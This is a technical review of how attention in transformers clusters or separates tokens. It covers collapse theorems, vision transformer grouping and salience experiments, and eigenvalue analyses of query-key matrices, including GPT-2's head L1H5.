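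Long contexts speed up collapse because attention spreads over more tokens unless the scores grow too. Rigollet lets β grow as γ times the logarithm of the number of tokens, the same kind of growth that keeps a marked token's share of the weight constant. If every pair of tokens starts with a cosine of 0.5 and the context is very long, a single attention layer makes all its outputs point the same way when γ is below 2. When γ is above 2, each token attends almost only to itself and the cosine stays at 0.5. The layer mixes some information without erasing the differences only when γ equals 2, and the cosine then rises to 0.8. Several long-context systems, including Qwen, use logarithmic scaling.

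### How the value matrix changes the outcome

The theorems so far assume a value matrix that leaves the vectors unchanged. *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same four mathematicians, examined other value matrices in a model without normalisation. Without normalisation, tokens can grow without limit, so most of the paper's results describe their positions after dividing out the growth that the value matrix alone would cause.

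The outcome depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the number the matrix multiplies it by.

| Value matrix | Query and key matrices | Where the tokens go |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each vector's query and key have a positive dot product | The boundary of a polytope (a solid with flat faces), in simulations nearly always its corners |
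| One largest eigenvalue, positive and not repeated | The same condition, but only along the leading eigenvector | At most three parallel hyperplanes (flat sheets one dimension short of the whole space) |
| Largest eigenvalue positive and shared by several directions | Same as in the first row | A polytope in those directions, no fixed position in the others |
| Minus the identity | Together equal to the identity | A single point at the origin, without any rescaling |

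In the second row, tokens end up with the same value in one coordinate but may differ in all the others, which is much weaker clustering than a collapse to one point. Some trained value matrices in ALBERT meet the eigenvalue condition, but the theorem also assumes that every layer has the same weights, as in ALBERT and few other models.

Geshkovski and colleagues call the tokens that attract the rest "leaders". They write that leaders are typically the tokens carrying the most information, but their proofs don't show this. In the one-dimensional case, the leaders are the tokens at the two ends of the line. With a single largest eigenvalue, they are the tokens with the largest component along its eigenvector. Whether those tokens matter for the output depends on what training has stored in that direction.

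On the sphere, changing the sign of the value matrix reverses the force, so when the matrix is minus the identity, the same attention weights push tokens apart and the energy falls. Attention therefore pulls tokens together only for particular value matrices, and training can produce others.

### Random weights and causal masks

Before training, a transformer's value matrices are random and differ from layer to layer. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) showed that two tokens passing through such layers end at either the same point or exactly opposite points when the product of the query and key matrices is the identity. In d dimensions, they can end at opposite points only if cosh(2β) > d − 2, which requires β to exceed about 1.4 for d = 10 and about 3.7 for d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2. Simulations in 4 to 10 dimensions, with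 40,000 runs per setting, matched the predicted threshold.

With the identity value matrix, tokens end up opposite each other with probability zero, so randomness does change the theorem. It preserves little of the information in the token vectors, though, because two opposite points still lie on a single line. For three or more tokens, Fedorov and colleagues found lasting opposite pairs in simulations but have no proof. They also saw no sign of the long-lived temporary clusters, which may therefore depend on every layer having the same weights.

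They then trained a 128-layer image classifier made only of attention and normalisation. It reached lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all value matrices started as the identity, the setting that makes the mathematics easiest, than when each started at random. The experiment doesn't establish that clustering caused the lower accuracy.

With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so it drifts to the leading eigenvector of the value matrix or to its negative. In 2024, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured that if the matrix's eigenvalues are positive and all different, every later token also ends up at one of these two points. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved this with a small example.

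Yi's value matrix stretches the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3. The first token sits at (1, 0) and the second at (−0.8, 0.6), about 143 degrees away. The query and key matrices are such that the second token gives one third of its weight to the first token and two thirds to itself. The weighted sum is

⅓ (8, 0) + ⅔ (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

This is exactly twice the second token's own vector. The pull points straight out of the sphere, and the token stays where it is.

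The balance is also stable. If the second token moves towards (−1, 0), its score with itself drops, and the first token pulls it back. If it moves the other way, that score rises, and the value matrix pushes it back towards (−1, 0). In a simulation of 20,000 random starts, about 38 per cent ended in such an arrangement. Yi also constructed a stable arrangement of three tokens, each at least 90 degrees from the others.

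The query and key matrices create these clusters, which are permanent, unlike those in the original model. But if the largest eigenvalue is repeated, every arrangement except full collapse becomes unstable again. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) adds a case in which attention changes over time. It compares a token to a small ball on a hill whose top keeps moving. If the top moves fast enough, the ball can get stuck partway, which corresponds to the token staying in an intermediate cluster.

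### Trained models compared with random ones

Geshkovski and colleagues supported their model with one measurement on a trained network, ALBERT XLarge. They fed it a Wikipedia paragraph and recorded the cosines between all pairs of token vectors. More of the cosines moved close to 1 with each layer, through the 24th and last. When they kept applying the same layer, up to 48 times in total, the clustering became stronger. But they used only one paragraph, and the model was not trained to apply the layer more than 24 times.

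An informal set of experiments, published as a forum post in 2026, compared trained GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT models with copies of GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base that had random weights of the same overall size. In the random GPT-2 Large, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by the fifth layer. The tokens in the random ALBERT collapsed almost completely into a single point, while those in the random GPT-2 stopped short of this, perhaps because each layer of GPT-2 pulls tokens towards a different point.

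In the trained models, the token vectors kept using about 250 dimensions by one measure, whereas in the random models they soon used far fewer. A standard clustering program found about 50 small clusters in each trained model, and fewer, tighter ones in the random GPT-2. The energy, which must rise according to the theorem, rose steadily in the random models but not in any trained model on any prompt. In trained GPT-2 Large it fell through most of the layers. In trained ALBERT Base, the tokens stayed apart for the model's usual 12 layers, then collapsed when the experiment kept applying the same layer.

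About half of the tokens in trained GPT-2 Large belonged to no cluster. From around the seventh layer, these unclustered tokens received almost 90 per cent of the attention, though this may be partly because many heads attend heavily to the first token.

The evidence covers only nine prompts, one of them a string of full stops, and models from 2018 or 2019. The clustering program counted even two nearby tokens as a cluster, so it would probably report many small clusters in points with no real grouping. The random GPT-2 also left roughly half of its tokens unclustered, so that figure is weak evidence about the effects of training. These were complete models, and random feed-forward layers can also make different inputs more alike, so attention may not be the only cause of the collapse.

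Trained weights still lead to much less collapse than random weights, as one would expect. A GPT-type model predicts the next token at each position from the vector at that position. If all the vectors were the same, it would make the same prediction everywhere. A model that predicts text well must therefore avoid full collapse, even if its architecture tends towards it.

### Purpose or obstacle

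Geshkovski and colleagues suggest a use for clustering by treating the final positions of the tokens as a probability distribution over the next token, so that a few clusters mean a few likely continuations. But GPT-type models compute that distribution from one position's vector, not from how the vectors of the whole text are spread out, so full collapse is better understood as something that training must counteract.

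Partial clustering could be useful, because treating similar tokens alike might help a model. Rigollet argues that several clusters let a transformer represent far more than a single one does. Training can also make attention cluster its inputs. Maulen Soto, Marion and Boyer (2025), in *Attention-based clustering*, studied a simplified layer with two heads and data drawn from a Gaussian mixture. They proved that minimising a suitable error, without any labels, moves the heads' parameters towards the mixture's true centres. That clustering comes from training, not from a tendency that attention has with any weights. Nobody has shown that the 50 or so clusters in the trained language models are useful in either of these ways.

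The forum post goes further and compares training to carving a sculpture. It claims that the weights learn which tokens should *not* attend to each other, rather than which should. Its evidence is that trained models' tokens divide more easily into groups that attend little to one another. But attention weights add up to one, so a head that takes weight from some tokens has to give it to others. Learning what to ignore is therefore the same adjustment as learning what to attend to, and the measurement doesn't show whether relevance guides it.

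## Vision transformers tested on grouping and on spotting the odd item

Images are convenient for testing whether trained attention groups its inputs, because an experimenter can decide in advance which parts belong together. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares called patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argued that these models group patches that look alike and do nothing that vision scientists would call attention. Like Shalizi, they object to the name "attention", but they judge the models against human vision and ran experiments.

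### Human attention and the two arguments

Mehrani and Tsotsos describe human visual attention as a set of mechanisms that limit processing to parts of the input, because analysing a whole scene would take too much computation. The stimulus can determine which part a person processes. For example, a red dot among green ones stands out at once, an effect called visual salience. Goals also matter, as when someone looks for a face in a crowd, and experiments suggest that goals even influence what people find salient. Mehrani and Tsotsos acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of attention, and Tsotsos's own taxonomy lists more than 20 kinds.

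Mehrani and Tsotsos argue from the formula for attention in transformers that it is a form of relaxation labelling, a method that computer vision researchers developed in the 1970s. The method gives each part of an image a tentative label, then adjusts it to fit the labels of its neighbours. A compatibility function scores how well two labels fit together. In a vision transformer, the token vector is the label, the dot product is the compatibility function, and in the standard model the whole image is the neighbourhood. Classic relaxation labelling repeats the adjustment until the labels agree, whereas each transformer layer makes one adjustment. Mehrani and Tsotsos conclude that attention shifts each patch towards those most compatible with it and produces groups of similar vectors.

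The comparison fits, but the conclusion follows only if the compatibility function favours similar labels. Relaxation labelling doesn't require that, since the function could give a high score to "sky" appearing above "sea". A QK matrix can also give high scores to dissimilar pairs, and a value matrix can push tokens apart, so the formula doesn't determine whether patches end up in groups.

They also point out that information in a vision transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones, whereas the brain also sends signals back, which lets goals and expectations affect early processing. They say that without this feedback, the model could have at most the stimulus-driven part of attention. They therefore tested for salience as well as grouping, and noted that evidence of grouping would not rule out attention.

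### The grouping images

Mehrani and Tsotsos generated 1,800 images, each with four rows of simple figures. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one feature: hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. In one version each figure fitted inside a single patch, and in two others the figures were larger. Mehrani and Tsotsos showed the images to pretrained models from five families (ViT, DeiT, BEiT, Swin and CvT) and recorded the output of the attention module in every layer, before the residual connection adds it to the token vectors.

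This output has many channels, one for each entry of a token vector. For each channel, Mehrani and Tsotsos scaled the values to between 0 and 1 and averaged them over the first group of figures (A₁), the second group (A₂) and the background (B). They then computed two measures:

Grouping index = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

Figure-background ratio = the larger of A₁ / B and A₂ / B

A grouping index of 0 means the two groups have the same average. At 0.2, one average is 1.5 times the other, and at 0.6 it is four times as large. In the standard ViT model, the index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The index was also clearly above zero in nearly all layers of the other models. The size of the figures made little difference in the one model that Mehrani and Tsotsos tested on all three versions.

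ViT's figure-background ratio stayed above 1 but fell steeply from the early layers to the late ones, so its outputs for the figures and the background became more alike. Swin and CvT, which tailor the transformer design to images, had fairly low ratios throughout.

These results are weaker evidence for grouping than they seem. The index can't be negative, so any difference between the two averages counts as grouping. A channel that responds to red would give red and blue figures different values even if every patch attended only to itself. To show that attention adds grouping, we would have to compare the index before and after the attention module.

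### The odd-item tests

To test salience, Mehrani and Tsotsos used two image sets that Kotseruba and colleagues published in 2019. The P3 set has 2,514 synthetic images, each a 7-by-7 grid of figures in which one differs in colour, orientation or size. The O3 set has 2,001 photographs, each showing one object that stands out, called the target, among similar objects called distractors.

They averaged the attention module's output over all channels to get one map per layer and treated high values as salient. On P3, a program checked the highest point of the map. If the target wasn't there, it masked that spot and moved to the next highest point, and so on. Each check counts as a fixation. For the standard ViT model, a random search would find 6 per cent of targets within 15 fixations, 10 per cent within 25, 20 per cent within 50 and 40 per cent within 100. A person usually notices such a target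 almost immediately.

The maps from ViT's attention modules found fewer targets than chance in most layers. Colour was the easiest feature, and detection peaked in the early layers. In the last layer of most other models, the maps also failed to beat chance. Maps made from the token vectors after the residual connection did better, generally beating chance and roughly matching convolutional networks built to predict salience. (Convolutional networks are an older type of image model that combines neighbouring pixels with fixed learned filters.)

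On the O3 photographs, Mehrani and Tsotsos divided the highest value on the target by the highest value on the distractors. This ratio should be above 1, but it was below 1 in every layer of every model except the later layers of two BEiT models. The ratio of background to target should be below 1, but it was above 1 in most models. However, the best figures they cite for purpose-built salience models are 1.4 for the first ratio and 1.52 for the second, so even those models give some of the background a higher value than the target.

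### What the module's output measures

Researchers more often plot attention weights, usually those of the class token, an extra token whose final vector the model uses to classify the image. A map of these weights shows what one token draws on. Mehrani and Tsotsos wanted to know which regions affect processing in later layers, so they used the attention module's output instead. This is a reasonable choice because the module passes its output to those layers.

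But selection concerns which patches the others draw from, and the output at a patch shows only what that patch received. Suppose every patch in a P3 image gives nearly all its attention weight to the odd item. Every patch then receives the same value vector, so the module's output is the same everywhere and the map is flat. The program would find the target only by chance, even though the model's attention weights clearly single it out.

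Averaging over channels adds another problem, because a strong negative response in one channel lowers the average and makes the patch look less salient. Mehrani and Tsotsos also left the class token out of their analysis, although in a classifier it is the token that most directly collects useful information from the patches.

The task is also a poor test of relevance. Training a model to name the main object in a photograph gives it little pressure to find the one onion that differs from the others. Its failure to highlight the onion shows that it lacks people's general response to oddness, but not that it ignores patches that help it classify. Mehrani and Tsotsos propose fine-tuning on the O3 photographs, which would be a fairer test, though they note that such training did not help convolutional salience models.

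Their conclusion about the word "attention" does not depend on the experiments. If attention means limiting processing to part of the input, a standard vision transformer does not have it, because every layer processes every patch.

### Similar patches early, dissimilar patches later

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) also used the O3 photographs in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, but measured attention weights in 16 models from six families. They chose one patch on the target and one on a distractor in each photograph, then added up each patch's attention to its own kind of object, to the other kind and to the background. In most models, patches in early layers attended mainly to their own kind. In deeper layers, more of the weight went to the other kind of object or to the background.

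The background result could also arise from heads spreading their weight more evenly. The background usually covers much of a photograph, so these heads would give it more weight overall even if they don't favor background patches over others.

A second analysis avoids this problem because it looks at the QK matrices directly. Pan and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple parts, which they call modes. Each mode has a direction u for the token that attends, a direction v for the token it attends to, and a strength σ. Leaving out the division by √d, the attention score between tokens i and j is

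score = Σₙ σₙ (xᵢ · uₙ)(vₙ · xⱼ)

A mode contributes a high score when token i points along u and token j points along v. Tokens with a feature attend to others that share it if u and v are the same direction, and to tokens with a different feature if u and v are at right angles. The earlier QK matrix, with a single 3 in the first row and second column, has one mode, with u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and σ = 3. The cosine between u and v is zero, so this is a pure case of matching without similarity.

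The average cosine between u and v, weighted toward stronger modes, was high in early layers and fell in deeper ones, reaching about zero in the middle layers of some models. Token vectors in these models already tend to point in somewhat similar directions. When Pan and colleagues accounted for this, the trend remained but the preference for similar tokens was weaker.

Training also affected the pattern. In several models, including the DINO family, which learns without labels, the cosine rose again in the last few layers. It also rose in SimMIM, which learns to fill in hidden patches, but this rise disappeared after fine-tuning on classification. Pan and colleagues suggest that filling in patches requires neighbouring tokens to be consistent, whereas classifying a scene requires information from different parts of it. If they are right, how much the same architecture favours similarity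 depends on the training task.

Many of the modes were easy to interpret. In one DINO model, animal faces attended to eyes, noses and mouths, the lower part of a car attended to its upper part and wheels, and a fish in someone's hand attended to the person. These pairs come from the images that scored highest for each mode, so they show what a mode responds to most strongly, not what it usually does. Pan and colleagues did not study the value matrices or change any modes to test whether they affected the output.

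*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) found the same general decline in the cosine in a model trained on labels and in DINOv2, a later DINO model. It also split each token vector into a part that depends only on the patch's position and a part that depends on the image content. Interactions involving content accounted for most of the attention scores in both models, so their heads mostly respond to what the patches contain, not just to where they are.

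### Grouping by object

Mehrani and Tsotsos tested grouping by simple features such as colour, but some vision transformers also represent which patches belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from two patches' token vectors whether the patches lie on the same object. With DINOv2-Large, it was right 90.2 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. In an image with two identical red cars, the cars were largely distinguishable in the middle layers, but later layers increasingly grouped them together. With MAE, another model that learns to fill in hidden patches, the classifier reached only 76.3 per cent, so the ability depends on training.

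*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that the signal is mostly local. The farther apart two patches of the same object are, the less likely the classifier is to link them, whatever the object's size. A weaker part of the signal doesn't fade with distance, but it depends on the type of object, so it also links separate objects of the same type.

Li and colleagues found that attention weights in the middle layers correlated only weakly with the classifier's same-object scores, at 0.16 and 0.20. A model can therefore represent objects well while its heads give much of their weight to other parts of the image, which would be expected if the heads also collect context from other objects.

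### Predicting how people group objects

Grouping in these models also resembles grouping in people. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether the dots were on the same object. The students were right about 90 per cent of the time. They answered faster when the dots were on the same object, and fastest when those dots were also close together. When the dots were on different objects, distance made little difference to their speed.

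To predict these times, Adeli and colleagues wrote a program that starts at the central dot and spreads to connected patches with similar queries, keys or values. The number of steps it takes to reach the other dot is the predicted reaction time. Over 1,020 combinations of photograph and dot position, the best predictions correlated at 0.25 with the students' times, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for convolutional networks. The program wrongly predicted that distance also matters when the dots are on different objects. The transformer itself doesn't spread anything step by step within an object, so the program adds that process.

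*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) studied the same students but replaced the spreading program with a small trained network that takes the final vectors of the two patches as input. The last column divides each model's correlation with the students' times by 0.42, the correlation between one half of the students and the other.

| Model | Training | Same-object accuracy | Share of the human ceiling |
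|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, transformer | Without labels | 91.9% | 0.83 |
| DINOv3, convolutional | Imitating a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% | 0.76 |
| MAE, transformer | Filling in hidden patches | 80.7% | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-21k, transformer | With labels | 72.2% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-21k, convolutional | With labels | 67.4% | 0.56 |

The convolutional DINOv3 network has no attention heads, yet it predicts human behavior better than the transformer trained on labels. Attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for human-like grouping. In the best models, patches on the same object have similar vectors. When Adeli and colleagues trained two label-trained transformers to copy DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches, the transformers' scores rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Copying only DINOv3's class-token vector did not improve the scores.

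These results support part of what Mehrani and Tsotsos claim, since vision transformers do group patches and similarity between token vectors predicts the groups well. But the results undermine the contrast in "grouping, not attention". The 2023 study draws on a theory that people group the parts of an object by spreading attention through it. On that theory, evidence of grouping is not evidence against attention.

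### What carries over to language models

The argument from relaxation labelling applies equally to language models, because the formula is the same. It also has the same gap as in vision models, since the compatibility function is learned and need not reward overall resemblance. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reports that high attention scores in large language models arise when query and key features line up in small learned subspaces. Some of these subspaces represent categories of meaning, and others represent which items belong together.

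The odd-item results have no direct counterpart in text, since they concern what stands out visually.

The argument from missing feedback is much weaker for language models. An image classifier receives only an image, so nobody can tell it what to look for. A language model's prompt can include an instruction, such as to list the dates in a letter, and that instruction can shape the queries of later tokens, as any earlier text can.

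Because of the causal mask, an instruction can change how the model represents the letter's tokens only if it comes before the letter. An instruction placed afterward can still change what later tokens draw from the letter. Text generation also provides a kind of feedback, because each word the model produces becomes input to every layer at the next step.

Mehrani and Tsotsos also require a system to limit its processing to part of the input, and none of this makes a language model do so. A standard model processes every token in every layer, whatever the prompt asks for. *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* (2026) describes a method that comes closer, for models that answer questions about images. The method scores each image patch by how strongly it interacts with the words of the question and passes only the highest-scoring patches to the remaining layers.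 This limits processing to part of the image according to a stated goal, although a separate scoring rule, rather than the attention heads, discards the patches.

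## A GPT-2 head that groups words by meaning but ignores the word itself

GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 text generators that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. One head, usually called L1H5 (layer 1, head 5, counting both from zero), groups words by meaning about as neatly as a clustering program would. Colours attend to other colours, animals to other animals, and "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "Friday". But a word in this head gives hardly any weight to itself or to earlier copies of itself. If attention were only soft clustering by similarity, these would get the most weight, because nothing is more similar to a word than the same word.

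### A fixed table of scores

A short research project, published as a forum post in 2025, studied the head. The researchers gave the model a jumble of words from several categories, beginning "blue sad cat purple purple 24", and marked where each word's attention should go if the head linked words of the same category but never a word to itself. They then measured how much of the attention weight went to the marked positions. L1H5 fitted the pattern best of all the heads in the model. When no earlier word belonged to the right category, the weight went to the first token, which many heads use as a fallback.

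To find out what the head depends on, they replaced the output of each earlier component with its average and measured the fit again. Only the embedding (the vector a token starts with) and the first feed-forward layer mattered. Removing the position information or the first layer's attention heads changed almost nothing. L1H5's score for a pair of words therefore depends only on the words themselves, so the researchers could compute it for any pair without running the model on a text. The best matches for "red" were spellings of "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white", but not "Red" or "RED". When they clustered about 3,000 common English tokens by these scores, the groups were easy to recognise.

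If the head's scores depend only on the two words being compared, "orange" matches "red" equally well in a text about paint and in one about fruit. The head also can't give more weight to the colour that the next word depends on than to one the text mentions in passing. Its weights follow relevance only as far as sharing a category happens to indicate it.

A jumble of words is also not ordinary text, and Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on the inner workings of neural networks, warned in 2026 that heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on specific datasets. An earlier survey of all 144 heads offers some reassurance about L1H5. It looked at the ten features most closely tied to each head's output, and L1H5 was one of only 14 heads whose ten features all seemed related. The survey described L1H5's features as having to do with succession or pairs, which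 fits days of the week and numbers but is narrower than "words of the same category".

L1H5 clearly groups words in its attention scores. The grouping claim also requires the head to pull those words' token vectors together. Whether it does is an open question, because the 2025 project studied where the head's weight goes but not what its value-output matrix does with the words it attends to.

### Mutual affinity and direction

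To explain the pattern, the researchers split the head's QK matrix in two. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part S and a skew-symmetric part T:

S = (M + Mᵀ) / 2 and T = (M − Mᵀ) / 2

Here Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The symmetric part gives tokens i and j the same score in both directions, so it measures their mutual affinity. The skew-symmetric part makes the score depend on direction, because whatever it adds when i attends to j, it subtracts when j attends to i.

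The earlier QK matrix has a 3 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere. Its symmetric part has 1.5 in both off-diagonal entries, and its skew-symmetric part has 1.5 in the first row and −1.5 in the second. The first token therefore scores 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 against the second, while the second scores 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 against the first.

A token's skew-symmetric score with itself has to equal its own negative, so it is always zero. Whether a word attends to itself depends, as far as the QK matrix goes, on the symmetric part and on the competition from other words. In L1H5 the symmetric part reproduced the whole pattern without any help, both the grouping and the avoidance of the word itself. The skew-symmetric part produced much smaller scores and had a negligible effect. (The causal mask still makes the actual attention one-way.)

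L1H5 thus behaves almost like a head with a symmetric QK matrix. Ordinary similarity is also symmetric, so the split alone doesn't explain why a word matches related words better than it matches itself.

### How a word can match its relatives better than itself

The explanation lies in the eigenvalues of the symmetric part. Such a matrix has eigenvectors p₁, p₂, … at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and the score of two token vectors x and y is

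x · Sy = Σₙ λₙ (pₙ · x)(pₙ · y)

Two tokens score higher when they point the same way along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, or opposite ways along one with a negative eigenvalue. A token always points the same way as itself, so negative eigenvalues can only lower its score with itself.

The simplest case is the matrix diag(1, −1), which has 1 and −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the first coordinate records that a word is a colour and the second records which colour it is. Let "red" be (0.95, 0.31) and "blue" be (0.95, −0.31). Their score with each other is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.31, or about 1.00, because the minus sign in the matrix cancels the one in "blue". The score of "red" with itself is 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.81.

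| Matrix | "red" with "red" | "red" with "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, which scores plain similarity | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| diag(1, −1) | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Changing one sign swaps the two scores. The first coordinate still raises the score for any pair of colours, and the second now raises it when the two colours differ.

With only one such coordinate, each colour has a single best partner. A head can treat a larger category evenly if it has more directions with negative eigenvalues. For example, three colours could share a coordinate of 0.95 and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane where both eigenvalues are −1, again at a distance of 0.31 from the origin. Each would then score about 0.95 with the other two and 0.81 with itself. As the category grows, the increase in score between different words shrinks, but the reduction in a word's score with itself stays the same.

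L1H5 seems to work in this way. Its scores were highest for pairs of words with a cosine of about 0.95 and dropped for closer pairs, although there were few of these. The researchers multiplied the negative eigenvalues by a factor and recomputed the scores. A factor of 1.1 strengthened the head's tendency to avoid matching a word with itself. A factor of 0, which removes the negative eigenvalues, made words match themselves more, and a factor of −0.5, which makes them positive, increased this further. The head still grouped words by category at every factor. This is good evidence that the negative eigenvalues cause the avoidance, though the experiment changed only the table of scores and did not test the model's predictions.

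A head with identical query and key matrices could not behave like L1H5, because such a head's QK matrix has no negative eigenvalues. A head with a Gaussian kernel could not either. So the head that looks most like a clustering device departs from plain similarity, even though its matching is almost perfectly mutual. L1H5 probably ignores the word itself because the residual connection already carries that word's vector forward, which would make a second copy redundant, but the project did not test this.

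### Negative eigenvalues in every head

The forum post reported that 33 of the symmetric part's 64 eigenvalues are negative and took this as a structural reason why the head avoids the word itself. O'Desky (2026) corrected the count in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*. The symmetric part has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, of which 64 are negative. The figure of 33 counts only the negative ones among the 64 largest in absolute value.

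The even split has nothing to do with L1H5 in particular. O'Desky checked all 9,512 heads in 14 text generators, from a GPT-2 variant with 6 layers to a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, and found exactly as many negative as positive eigenvalues in every head. He also proved that nearly any choice of query and key matrices has this result, provided that the queries and keys have at most half as many entries as the token vectors. One can see why by writing a token's unscaled score with itself, the dot product of its own query q and key k, as a difference of two squares:

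q · k = ¼ ‖q + k‖² − ¼ ‖q − k‖²

When queries and keys have 64 entries each, the first square gives 64 positive directions and the second gives 64 negative ones. If the query and key matrices are identical, q − k is always zero, so the negative directions disappear.

Heads that attend strongly to the current token have just as many negative eigenvalues as L1H5, so having them can't be what sets L1H5 apart. The difference depends on how large the negative eigenvalues are and how far the word vectors extend along their eigenvectors. The scaling experiment is still valid after this correction because it changed the eigenvalues' sizes.

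Training does affect the sizes of the eigenvalues. By O'Desky's measure, the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in 57 per cent of the 9,512 heads, and the two roughly balance in 29 per cent. The negative ones outweigh the positive in the other 14 per cent, and in 29 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small. If token vectors pointed in random directions, heads with mostly negative weight would tend to score tokens negatively against themselves. Real token vectors are not random, and O'Desky cautions that these measures do not identify what a head computes. Still, they suggest that a minority of heads, though not a tiny one, tend away from matching a token to itself.

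Grouping words by meaning also appears to be a minority pattern in studies of attention weights. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) added up the attention weights of BERT's heads over many texts and found that they centred on the token itself or one of its immediate neighbours. The weights in a single text can be distributed quite differently, and in BERT's last layers most of the weight went to full stops and commas. They also compared the heads' output vectors. One head in the last layer gave similar outputs to repetitions of the same word, such as "airport", while another linked different words, such as "war" and "government".

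### How symmetric trained models are

L1H5 is also unusual in that its skew-symmetric part matters little. Saponati and colleagues found that encoder-only models are more symmetric than decoder-only ones. They scored each layer by comparing the sizes of its symmetric and skew-symmetric parts. On their scale, 1 is fully symmetric, 0 is what random matrices give and −1 is fully skew-symmetric. The table shows the median score over each model's layers.

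| Model | Trained to | Symmetry score |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | Fill in missing words | 0.72 |
| BERT-base | Fill in missing words | 0.51 |
| BEiT-large | Fill in missing image patches | 0.26 |
| ModernBERT-base | Fill in missing words | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Predict the next token | 0.15 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Predict the next token | 0.12 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Predict the next token | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Predict the next token | 0.00 |

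The printed formula would give a fully symmetric matrix a score of 2 instead of 1, so the ranking of scores is more reliable than their absolute values.

They explain the difference by how training changes the QK matrix. When token j helps predict token i, training adds a multiple of a matrix built from the two token vectors. When i helps predict j, training adds a multiple of that matrix's transpose. A model that fills in missing words can learn from both directions, and if the two multiples are about equal, as the proof assumes, the sum is nearly symmetric. A model that predicts the next token only uses the earlier token to predict the later one, so there is no transposed update to balance the first.

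The training task can't be the whole explanation, though, because ModernBERT is trained to fill in missing words, yet its score is close to GPT-2's. LLaMA 3 and Mistral also differ from GPT-2 in that several heads share one key matrix, which may contribute to their scores of zero.

O'Desky measured heads individually and found a bias towards symmetry in text generators too. Depending on the model, between 76 and 99 per cent of heads were more symmetric than random matrices are on average, and some were almost entirely symmetric. The two results are compatible because a head can be only slightly more symmetric than the random average.

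In another experiment, Saponati and colleagues started some encoder-only models with identical query and key matrices, so that every head at first scored tokens by a true similarity, and then let training change the two matrices separately. On two of three datasets, the 12-layer models that started this way reached the ordinary models' final error 20 and 35 per cent sooner, and on the third they gained nothing. Training moved the heads away from pure similarity by making the matrices less symmetric, though they stayed more symmetric than those of models with a random start.

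### Changing one part at a time

Several papers from 2026 use the same split. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* proposes a new attention design and uses the split because part of its mathematical analysis holds only for a symmetrised version of the scores. *Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition* applies it to image generators, where the symmetric part preserved the overall structure of objects and the skew-symmetric part carried fine, irregular detail.

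Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, edited QK matrices in three models that describe pictures. In the middle third of the layers, they removed the strongest few modes of every head's QK matrix, or of only its symmetric or skew-symmetric part. Such models sometimes mention objects that aren't there. The table gives a score for these mentions, where lower is better.

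| Model | Unedited | Whole matrix edited | Symmetric part edited | Skew-symmetric part edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.44 | 28.56 | 29.53 | 31.60 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.81 | 33.23 | 33.43 | 33.98 |
| Pixtral-12B | 34.14 | 33.81 | 34.10 | 35.09 |

In the first two models, editing the symmetric part alone gave about two thirds of the improvement. The improvement was sizeable only in Qwen, and in Pixtral the symmetric edit did almost nothing. Removing randomly chosen modes from Qwen lowered its score by only 0.11, so the effect in Qwen depends on the strongest modes. Editing the skew-symmetric, or directional, part helped none of the models and lowered Qwen's score on a yes-or-no test about which objects a picture contains from 86.2 to 82.9, so that part is evidently useful.

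Tiwari and colleagues suspect that the strongest mutual matches encode general expectations about what goes with what, which can override the picture. Consistent with this, the edited Qwen model gave the image about 0.4 percentage points more attention per layer in its later layers. If they are right, these heads match things that usually belong together even when the match is irrelevant to the picture. They also call the symmetric part a measure of "content-similarity", but L1H5 is a counterexample. Its matches are mutual, yet it matches "red" with "blue" rather than with "red" itself, which is the most similar word.

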